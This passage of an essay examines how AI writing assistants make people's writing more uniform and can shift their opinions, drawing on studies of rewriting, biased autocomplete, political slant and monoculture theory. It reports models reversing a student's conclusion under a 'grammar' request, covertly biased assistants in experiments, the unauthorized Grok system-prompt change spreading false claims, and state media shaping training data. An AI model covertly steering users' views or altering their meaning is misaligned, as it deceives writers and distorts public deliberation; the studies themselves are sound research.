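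The models also changed the wording more than students did. Students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. When asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. In letters to the council, this would mean fewer sentences like "I walk my daughter along that road".

One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "persistent cons", and that perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The correction reversed the student's reason and turned a doubt about the technology into a call for better preparation.

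Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed conclusions in this way, but they give examples, not a count. The prompts also included the expert's comments, some of which were about content, and these could have prompted changes beyond grammar. The comments probably don't explain the shifts, though, because the emotional tone of the essays changed even more without them.

A more serious limitation applies to all the rewriting experiments with Reddit stories, abstracts and student essays. The researchers treated the model's output as the final text, so no writer decided what to keep. A student who checked each correction might have noticed that the model had swapped the drawbacks and the benefits. The experiments measure how much a model changes when nobody checks its work. That is an upper limit on the changes that reach the council from careful people, and perhaps a fair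 estimate for people in a hurry.

### Does the meaning survive?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps the core meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it alters the meaning. Both can be right, partly because they studied different kinds of text. A model can soften the conclusion of an essay for or against self-driving cars, but a story about someone tied to a chair has no conclusion to soften.

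The studies also used different measures. Because embeddings measure stance poorly, an essay whose last paragraph changes sides could still score above 0.95. The figure is also hard to interpret because Sourati and colleagues compared each rewrite only with its own original, so we don't know how high two unrelated stories would have scored.

Even if 0.95 does mean that a text has barely changed, many small changes in a shared direction can make a collection much more uniform. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18.2 degrees between two embeddings. Suppose two residents' letters have a similarity of 0.50, which is an angle of 60 degrees, and rewriting moves each letter 18.2 degrees straight towards the other. The similarity between the rewritten letters is then

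$$\cos(60^\circ-2\times 18.2^\circ)=\cos 23.6^\circ\approx 0.92$$

Each letter is still very close to its original, but the two are now nearly as close to each other. This is the extreme case, since real letters won't shift directly toward each other. But the common direction that Abdulhai and colleagues found is the kind of shift that would bring letters closer together.

A rewritten letter to the council will most likely keep its subject and most of its points. It is less certain to take the same side, and nobody has measured how often the side changes.

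### Richer words and more similar ideas

The largest body of evidence from real writers comes from US college admissions, where applicants write personal statements, usually about their own lives. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the statements of 372,793 applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later essays used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay were closer to one another in meaning, and whole essays were more alike across applicants.

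Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike in both words and content. Later work also found less variety in content but more variety in vocabulary, at least with newer models.

The admissions data show how essays changed but not which applicants used a model. An earlier version of the study, *Impersonal Statements*, covered more than 160,000 essays, and its checks ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. But in June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions while still letting universities consider applicants' own accounts of how race had affected their lives, which may have altered what applicants wrote about. The ruling matters here because the shift was strongest among applicants from racial and linguistic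 minorities.

Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, which are better evidence that models cause the pattern. According to a commentary in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and had a model either revise them or write new ones. Both methods produced essays that used more varied words but were less distinct, though the revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones. Revising a person's own draft therefore keeps some, but not all, of what makes it different.

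Readers may not notice that the ideas have become more alike. Raters judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, and the richer vocabulary accounted for this. They did so even when they considered many essays together, which should have made the similarity easier to see. If council staff read the same way, they could find a pile of polished letters unusually thoughtful.

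Not every collection of published text has become more uniform. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers, going back to 1982, from CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence rhythm did not become more regular. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT, but by 2026 the amount had returned to its historical level.

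The richer vocabulary is what we would expect from the admissions study, and Kosch and colleagues measured style, not ideas, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about ideas. Shared phrasing returned to its old level, which is harder to reconcile with a steady convergence in wording. It may have returned because researchers have their own results to report and spend months on a paper, whereas a resident may spend five minutes on a letter.

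### When the writer steps in

People who get their ideas from a model can produce similar texts even when they do the writing themselves. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a model, and those writers' stories got better ratings but resembled one another more. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the ideas overlapped more across the group because the model had suggested similar things to different people.

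Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, varied which steps of writing a story people did. Each story went through six steps: a plan, a first draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person did each step, and for others GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, did all six. For the rest, people did one kind of job and the model did everything else. The study had 333 participants.

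Li and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between stories that different chains wrote from the same prompt. All-human chains averaged 0.53 and all-model chains 0.19. The table gives the results for the mixed chains, with a rough equivalent for someone writing to the council.

| The person's only job | A resident's equivalent | Diversity of the final stories |
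|---|---|---|
| Revise the model's drafts | She edits the chatbot's letter before she sends it | 0.40 |
| Plan the story | She lists her reasons and the chatbot writes the letter | 0.36 |
| Write the first draft from the model's plan | She writes from the chatbot's outline and then has it polished | 0.28 |
| Review the drafts | She tells the chatbot what to improve | 0.21 |

When people only reviewed the stories, the results were about as uniform as if no person had taken part, because the model's revisions mostly left out the reviewers' suggestions. Giving people any of the other jobs made the stories more varied, but even the best of these arrangements produced much less variety than a chain made up entirely of people.

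The difference between planning and writing comes from how the model revises. In the all-model chains, 44 percent of the changes were paraphrases, and many of the rest added detail. People more often cut or repurposed parts of a story. Because the model kept the events and changed the words, a person's plan survived the later steps fairly well. A person's draft lost more of its diversity in revision, and it had less to begin with because the writer was following the model's plan. Someone who writes a letter from her own ideas and then has it polished should do better than the 0.28 in the table suggests.

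Editing last preserved the most diversity because no model worked on the text afterwards. It also had the lowest average creativity rating of the four, 4.54 out of 7 against 5.33 for reviewing, although the differences among them were not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues told participants not to use AI and blocked copying and pasting, but they still discarded 40 of the 467 stories they collected. The discarded stories included an off-topic one about a dragon and a world without pain, which several people in separate chains had submitted. The researchers suspected it came from an outside source.

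The participants had instructions to make the stories as creative as possible, and the revisers cut and changed a lot. A resident who uses a chatbot to write a letter opposing a road has no such instructions. If she only glances over the letter and fixes the name of her street before sending it, it will be about as distinctive as the model made it, even though she was the last to edit it.

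## When the shared model carries an opinion

Someone who only glances at a chatbot's letter before sending it may pass on the model's opinion along with its style. A resident who hasn't made up her mind about the bypass might ask for help with a letter, get several sensible reasons to oppose the road, and send them because she sees nothing wrong with them. Her neighbour might plan to write about jobs but accept a suggested sentence about noise instead. If thousands of people accept suggestions like these from the same model, many of their letters may take the same side.

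### Experiments with biased assistants

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions word by word. They didn't know that the researchers had instructed the assistant to explain why social media is good for society for about half of them, and why it is bad for the rest.

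Independent judges then labelled the sentences in the replies. People who wrote alone argued that social media was bad in 38 percent of their sentences and good in 28 percent. Compared with them, people with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average reply by about 0.29. That is enough to move a group from leaning slightly against social media to leaning in favor of it.

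Opinions shifted too, but less than the writing did. In a survey after the writing task, 45 percent of the people who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The text shifted by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, and opinions shifted by about a fifth of one. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the assisted group would lean further toward the assistant's view than a random unaided person about 64 percent of the time in the text and 56 percent in the survey. With no effect, both figures would be 50 percent.

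Paid participants may accept suggestions just to finish sooner, which explains part of the result. Text shifted by 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

Suggestions can also influence the sentences that people type themselves. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, showing each a replay of their session. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". The interviews suggest that people began asking whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen instead of asking themselves what they thought.

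Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When the assistant had raised a topic at least once, the odds that the person wrote about it were about four times as high. They were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves. Some of this link probably runs the other way, because the assistant continues a person's text, so it will suggest more about addiction to someone already writing about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and both assisted groups covered a narrower range of topics. Two interviewees disliked the suggestions so much that they argued against them, which meant they still wrote about the assistant's topics.

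In the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinion only after they had finished writing, when the assistant might already have influenced the answer. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant that gave suggestions favouring it. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the assistant favoured, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group only read a list of the same arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less.

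In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote or telling them about it afterwards didn't reduce the shift.

Mor Naaman, a co-author of these experiments and of the 2023 one, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania are enough to flip an election. But the experiments measured attitudes soon after writing, not votes, and nobody knows whether the shifts last. In early tests, GPT-3's suggestions also ended up agreeing with participants who argued strongly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues added a second hidden instruction just before the latest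 sentence to keep the assistant biased. Without that reminder, an assistant's suggestions would presumably lose their bias more easily.

### What ordinary assistants do to a view

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without telling them to take a side. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, bullet points and a full paragraph. A model then wrote a new paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23 percent of the model's paragraphs, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred the model's version to their own.

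About 10,000 readers, who didn't know a model was involved, rated the paragraphs. With a model's help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, though slightly less angry. This looks like the opposite of what Abdulhai and colleagues found in their experiment, where heavy users of a model produced neutral essays about money and happiness. The results probably differ because those writers could ask for an essay without stating a view, whereas Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position.

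An effect of this kind makes both supporters and opponents of the bypass sound firmer, so it doesn't push the crowd to one side, but it hides how strongly people feel. Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unsure gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed sure gained only 2.6. A council reading the assisted letters would find it harder to tell a resident who mildly dislikes the road from one who is adamantly against it.

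When a user names a subject but not a side, the model has more room to supply one. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular online voting guides. They asked for 77 types of text about each proposal, such as letters and opinion pieces, and used another model to label the stance of every reply. People have not yet finished checking those labels.

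Given neutral requests, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote mostly one-sided texts in favor on 50. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favor), Grok averaged +1.2 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about zero. People who write with Grok may therefore get text with a different slant than people who use the other models.

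No model opposed any proposal in most of its replies, perhaps partly because of how the requests were worded. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already favours adoption. The five models other than Grok also supported, on average, both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although those proposals have opposing aims. A model's replies may therefore follow the user's wording. If residents copy the title of the council's consultation into a chatbot, that title could tilt all their letters the same way, whatever the model's political leaning.

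### Where a common slant comes from

Some slants are unintended side effects of training. Röttger and colleagues found that all three models they tested made writers seem more extreme. They think the most likely cause is preference tuning, because raters may favor answers that sound confident and well informed. Sourati and colleagues add in their review that models tend to reflect dominant, often Western, cultural assumptions. When users ask a model to speak for a particular group, the reply may capture only the group's average view.

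A provider can also introduce a slant through the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its model. On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. For several hours Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI did not reveal who was responsible.

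The change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the checks on changes and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

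Users caught the May change quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. A subtler instruction could go unnoticed for longer. The assistant in the 2023 experiment also had a hidden instruction, and only 10 percent of the people who shared its opinion noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it.

Outsiders can influence a model without any access to it by filling the web with text that developers later use for training. Waight, Yang and colleagues trace this process for Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text used to train models, for long passages from news that the state had scripted or selected, and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. Among documents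 that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained the open model Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

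Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they looked for signs of the same influence in the models' answers. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent on questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, the less free a country's press was, the more favorably models tended to describe its government in the local language relative to English.

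Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these results has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on the results taken together. They believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, because the state was writing for human readers, but they warn that governments now have a reason to influence models deliberately. If they are right, people who use the same chatbot may get different slants in different languages, and those who use it in the same language will tend to get the same one.

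### When a provider becomes a coordinator

The organiser of a letter campaign knows what the letters argue, wants them to argue it and can change the text. The table shows whether the same three conditions hold for a slant in a shared model.

| Origin of the slant | Who knows about it? | Who wants it? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of training | The provider, if someone has measured it | Nobody | The provider, perhaps at a cost in popularity |
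| Hidden instruction | Whoever wrote it | Whoever wrote it | The provider, quickly |
| Outsiders' text in the training data | Possibly nobody | The outsiders, though they may have had only human readers in mind | The provider, with difficulty |

If a company slants its model on purpose and hides it, there is a strong argument for calling the company a coordinator. It has a plan, and by changing the model's instructions once, it can alter the letters of thousands of residents who have never been in touch with one another. These letters may be worse evidence of public opinion than form letters, because people who sign a form letter can read it and decide whether they agree with its side, while users of a secretly slanted assistant don't know that a campaign exists.

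A provider that knows about a slant it didn't intend is a harder case. Röttger and colleagues showed that a provider could reduce a model's tendency to make writers seem extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect, but generating several drafts and picking the one that a trained scoring model judged closest to the writer's own position cut the tendency from 7.4 points to 3.4. The share of writers who preferred the model's text to their own also fell, from 58.9 to 48.8 percent, because the chosen drafts sounded less confident and less clear. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to make such a change. A company that knows all this and chooses not to change its model shares responsibility for the result.

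The opposing argument is that responsibility for an effect is different from coordination. The provider doesn't decide who writes to the council, when, or about which road. It also can't offer a model with no slant. Bruinsma and colleagues cite work arguing that a complete absence of political judgment is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable. If knowing about the slant and controlling the model were enough to count as coordination, every provider would be coordinating all its users as soon as somebody audited its model. The same reasoning would make a newspaper the coordinator of every reader who repeats its arguments. The word "coordination" would then no longer distinguish a campaign from a common influence.

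Intent is therefore the better test of coordination. A provider becomes a coordinator when it chooses a side, builds it into the model and relies on its users to spread it. The Grok incident is at most a partial case. Somebody evidently intended the change, but xAI disowned it, and Grok posted the claims itself instead of putting them into its users' letters. A government that planted text in training data to influence what people write would also be a coordinator, even if neither the provider nor the users knew.

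Users also have more freedom than either argument may imply. They can switch to a model with different habits or reject what a model offers. About a quarter of the people with an assistant rejected its text throughout the 2023 experiment. Users can also ask a model to argue the other side. The six models that Bruinsma and colleagues tested complied on average with 83 to 93 percent of requests for a text in favor of a proposal and 97 to 99 percent of requests for one against it.

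These freedoms help least when a resident asks for a letter before she has formed a view, because she has nothing to check the draft against.

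## How sensible individual choices add up to a monoculture

A resident who sends the council a chatbot's letter is usually making a sensible choice, because the letter is clear and takes only a few minutes. But individually sensible choices can add up to a result nobody would have picked. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

In their setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that both can use. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms go in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

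In this invented example of what can go wrong, two firms choose from three candidates, two good and one bad. Staff at each firm rank the bad candidate first 20 percent of the time, second 40 percent and last 40 percent, and the two firms' staff make their mistakes independently. The algorithm ranks the bad candidate first only 10 percent of the time, second 45 percent and last 45 percent. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring a good candidate.

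| | The other firm uses its staff | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 74% | 72% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 82% | 72.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it, and their average chance of avoiding the bad candidate is 72.5 percent, compared with 74 percent if both had relied on their staff. The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm. But the firm that hires second takes the second name on the same list, so it hires the bad candidate 45 percent of the time. That figure is 32 percent when both firms use their staff, because the second firm's list may not repeat the first firm's mistake.

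Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under one standard description of ranking errors, an algorithm can create this trap no matter how accurate the staff are. The algorithm must be only somewhat better than the staff, because a much better one helps everybody. The losses in their worked cases are small. In one, the total value of the people hired is about 4 percent lower than with staff rankings. In another, with three firms, each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under a different standard description of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm does no harm.

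### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved a limit on the damage for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The price of anarchy is the best total value the group could reach, divided by the total in the worst stable outcome, where no firm would gain by changing only its own choice. In this kind of market it is never more than 2, so in any stable outcome the firms together get at least half the value they could have had.

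The proof compares the stable outcome with the best one. When each firm's turn comes in the stable outcome, some of the people it would hire in the best outcome may already have been hired by earlier firms, while the rest are still available. If the people already hired account for at least half the best outcome's value, the firms together already have at least half of it. Otherwise, more than half is still available, and the firms could get it by switching to the advice they would use in the best outcome. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting more than half.

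The limit depends on each source of advice being at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, however the other candidates are ranked. Biased advice can break this condition. If the right order can be as little as 80 percent as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to about 2.6. With no restriction on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

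Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that people worry too much about monoculture in decisions like these. They point out that human judges also share mistakes, such as overrating attractive candidates, so separate staff rankings are less independent than the theory assumes. A single algorithm could also pool many sources of information and do better than separate ones, though this may be too expensive in practice. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) shows that applicants as a group do better under a shared ranking, other things being equal.

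Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a shared system explores too little. Suppose people take turns choosing between two options, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it and never learn that it was better. Separate groups that keep their own records are less likely to all make this mistake. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, society identifies the better option more often when the groups are separate. But they add that even a small amount of randomness, or a few people who ignore the recommendations, can provide enough exploration.

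### How writers drift toward a shared style

Style has no right answer, so a shared habit of phrasing is not a mistake in the way that a bad hire is. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out mathematically what sharing a language model does in this case. They represent a writer's style as a set of shares that add up to 1, one for each stylistic feature, such as a word choice or a sentence pattern, and they represent the language model's output in the same way. At each step, the writer's style moves part of the way towards a mixture of the style she prefers and the model's style:

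$$p_i^{t+1}=(1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t+\alpha_i\big[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i+\lambda_i\,q\big]$$

Here $p_i^t$ is the style of writer $i$ at step $t$, $r_i$ is her fixed preferred style, and $q$ is the model's style. Her pull to conform is $\lambda_i$, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and $\alpha_i$ is how quickly she adapts. Each step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so if $\alpha_i$ is 0.3, only about 3 percent is left after ten steps.

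Suppose there are only two features, formal phrases and plain ones. One resident would like to use formal phrases 90 percent of the time and her neighbour 10 percent, so their preferred styles are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their chatbot's style is (0.6, 0.4), and $\lambda$ is 0.8 for both. The shares of formal phrases they end up with are

$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6=0.66 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.6=0.50$$

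The two final styles are therefore (0.66, 0.34) and (0.50, 0.50).

Thejaswi and colleagues measure the difference between two styles with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each style with the average of the two:

$$JS(p,p')=\frac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k p'_k\ln\frac{p'_k}{m_k},\qquad m=\frac{p+p'}{2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much a reader would learn from one randomly chosen phrase about which of the two people wrote it. In nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical styles to about 0.69 for styles with no features in common. The average of the preferred styles is (0.5, 0.5), so their divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence between the final styles is about 0.013.

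The divergence falls by a factor of 28, but the gap between the two residents' shares of formal phrases falls only by a factor of five, from 80 percentage points to 16. When styles are close, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it can fall much more sharply than the writing changes.

### When the model learns from its users

Developers may train later models on text that earlier ones helped people to write. Thejaswi and colleagues let the shared model's style shift at each step towards the average of its users' current styles. The model's style settles at an average of their preferred styles, weighted towards people who conform less. In the example, the two residents conform equally, so the model moves from 60 percent formal phrases to 50. The residents end at 58 and 42 percent, the same 16-point gap as without retraining.

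The result changes if some people conform more than others, because the writers who conform least can set the style for everyone else. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 for the resident and 0.9 for her neighbour, her own style counts five times as much as his in the retrained model, which settles at 77 percent formal phrases. She ends at 83 percent and he ends at 70, a gap of 13 points. The gap would have been 20 points if the model had stayed fixed.

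Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) reach a bleaker conclusion about retraining in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*. In their theory, users decide how much to tell an AI system about what they want, and explaining takes effort. A resident with typical views sends the default letter, which suits her well enough. A resident with very unusual views would take longer to explain them than to write the letter, so she writes it herself. Residents in between use the system but don't find it worth explaining everything, so their letters end up furthest from what they wanted.

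If developers then train the next system on these letters, it will underestimate how much people vary. Its letters will be closer to the average, and users will have to work harder to steer it away from the average. Some stop trying, so the next round of letters is more uniform still. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral", and it can happen even if the system makes no errors. If everyone uses the system and people's preferences vary only within fixed limits, all the output eventually becomes identical.

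The two theories disagree because Thejaswi and colleagues hold each person's pull to conform constant, while in the other theory it can grow as the system becomes more uniform. Which is more accurate depends on whether users find newer models harder to steer. The spiral also stops short of total uniformity if people can choose to write without the system. In the simulations by Castro and colleagues, people with unusual preferences stop using it, their own writing brings variety back into the training data, and the cycle starts again.

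### Personalization as a remedy

A developer could instead give each writer a model that adapts to her. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that a share $\rho$ of each personalized model's new material comes from its own user and the rest from everybody. If everyone has the same pull to conform, the final gap between two writers is

$$p_i^*-p_j^*=\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}\,(r_i-r_j)$$

The table applies this to the two residents, again with $\lambda$ at 0.8.

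| What the residents use | Resident's formal phrases | Neighbour's formal phrases | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Shared model that stays fixed | 66% | 50% | 0.013 |
| Shared model retrained on both | 58% | 42% | 0.013 |
| Personalized, half from the user's own text | 63% | 37% | 0.036 |
| Personalized, nine-tenths from the user's own text | 79% | 21% | 0.17 |
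| Personalized, only from the user's own text | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |

A half-personalized model restores little of the lost difference between writers, and most of the benefit comes only when nearly all the new material it learns from is the user's own. Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with ten features, who varied in how strongly they were pulled to conform. The average divergence between writers fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 when the models learned only from the whole population, but only to 0.171 when each model learned only from its own user.

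This remedy works in theory partly because the theory assumes that each person's preferred style never changes. If reading a chatbot's prose changes what a writer likes, a personalized model will learn and preserve the changed taste. The model also needs examples of the writer's style, and a resident who writes one letter to the council a year may not have provided any. Castro and colleagues suggest making it easier for users to say what they want, for example through standing instructions or by voice. In their simulations, this does the most good when it helps the people with the most unusual preferences.

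### Why writers conform more than is good for the group

Conforming is partly a choice, and Thejaswi and colleagues ask what writers would choose if each thought only of herself. In their theory, a writer gains from being close to the language model's style, which readers find clear and polished. She loses by moving away from her own style, and gains from being different from other writers. Each of these three concerns depends on squared distances between styles, and their weights are $b$, $c$ and $\theta$.

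The difference between two writers belongs to both of them. When one moves towards the common style, the other becomes less distinctive too, but the first writer has no reason to take that into account. Someone who refuses to conform doesn't escape the loss, because the people around her are converging. If all writers have the same weights, the level of conformity they choose and the level that would be best for them as a group are

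$$\lambda_{\text{chosen}}=\frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_{\text{best}}=\frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}$$

If a numerator is negative, the level is 0. The value of distinctiveness counts twice in the second formula because that formula also includes what each writer's distinctiveness is worth to the others.

The price of monoculture is the diversity at the best level of conformity divided by the diversity at the level the writers choose. It equals 1 if their choice loses no diversity. The table shows three invented groups with $c = 1$.

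| Value of polish, $b$ | Value of being different, $\theta$ | Conformity chosen | Conformity best for the group | Price of monoculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.25 |

All three groups conform to the same degree, so measuring only how alike their texts have become would not show whether the convergence is harmful. That depends on how much the writers value being different, which isn't evident from the texts.

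The price of monoculture has no general upper limit, unlike the price of anarchy in hiring. But it compares only diversity, while the price of anarchy compares total value, so a price of monoculture of 6.25 does not mean that a group has lost five-sixths of its well-being.

Thejaswi and colleagues proved these formulas for writers who each depart from the model's style in their own direction, with no overlap. Under some further conditions, the conclusion also holds for writers who depart in opposing directions, as the two residents do. It can fail when two people share a quirk. For example, if both use many semicolons and one stops, the other stands out more.

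In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) found the same conflict between private gain and collective loss in real writers. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some wrote alone, and others first saw five ideas from GPT-4o. Raters who didn't know who had used AI scored the second group's metaphors three to four points higher out of 100 for aptness and explanation, but those metaphors were also more alike. The AI's ideas improved novelty and surprise most in the weakest metaphors, and not at all in the best ones from people writing in a second language.

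Other theorists expect the individual advantage to prevail. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) simulates populations in which people who let AI do their work displace those who use it to support their own thinking, even though the group then progresses more slowly. Using AI to support thinking survives only if groups also compete with one another.

### Testing the assumptions

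Thejaswi and colleagues study only style, not arguments or opinions. The metaphor experiment suggests that ideas can stay varied while style converges. A third group of writers thought of their own metaphors and used GPT-4o only to help explain why the metaphors fitted. Their metaphors were about as varied as those of people who wrote alone, but the texts were more alike when Dong and Yakura included the explanations. Residents who bring their own reasons to a chatbot may therefore send letters that sound alike but make different points.

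The simulations illustrate the equations but don't test them. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the writers' styles and pulls to conform at random, and they say these settings are not estimates of how people behave. The simulations also leave out colleagues, reviewers, news and everything else that shapes how people write. Shared phrasing in the CHI conference papers rose and then fell back, which is also hard to reconcile with a steady pull towards a common style.

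The main results also assume that everyone uses the same model, or a personal version of it, and never switches. Raghavan's *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) uses the game Scattergories to explain why people might switch. Players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. A player who sees her opponent using ChatGPT has a reason to pick a different chatbot, because the same one is likely to give them both the same answers. In Raghavan's theory, stronger competition produces more varied output, though still less than would be best for the players as a group. He tested this by having language models play the game, and found that the best model to use changed with the amount of competition.

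A resident objecting to a road usually gains nothing by making an unusual case. She may prefer the argument everyone else is making, because it sounds like the one the council will take seriously.

Dong and Yakura doubt that switching models would help much. They had three language models imitate all their human participants, giving each model the participants' ages, first languages and other details. Every set of imitated metaphors was more uniform than every human set. But each set came from a single model, so the test doesn't show what happens when different people use different models, which tend to differ more in phrasing than in meaning.

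### When sounding alike is useful

Common conventions also have benefits. A clerk who reads a thousand letters works faster if each one states its request at the top and gives its reasons in order. Conventions reduce errors too, and make it easier for readers to judge unfamiliar writers. In the theory of Thejaswi and colleagues, this is the case where $\theta$ is 0, and the convergence that writers choose is exactly what is best for them.

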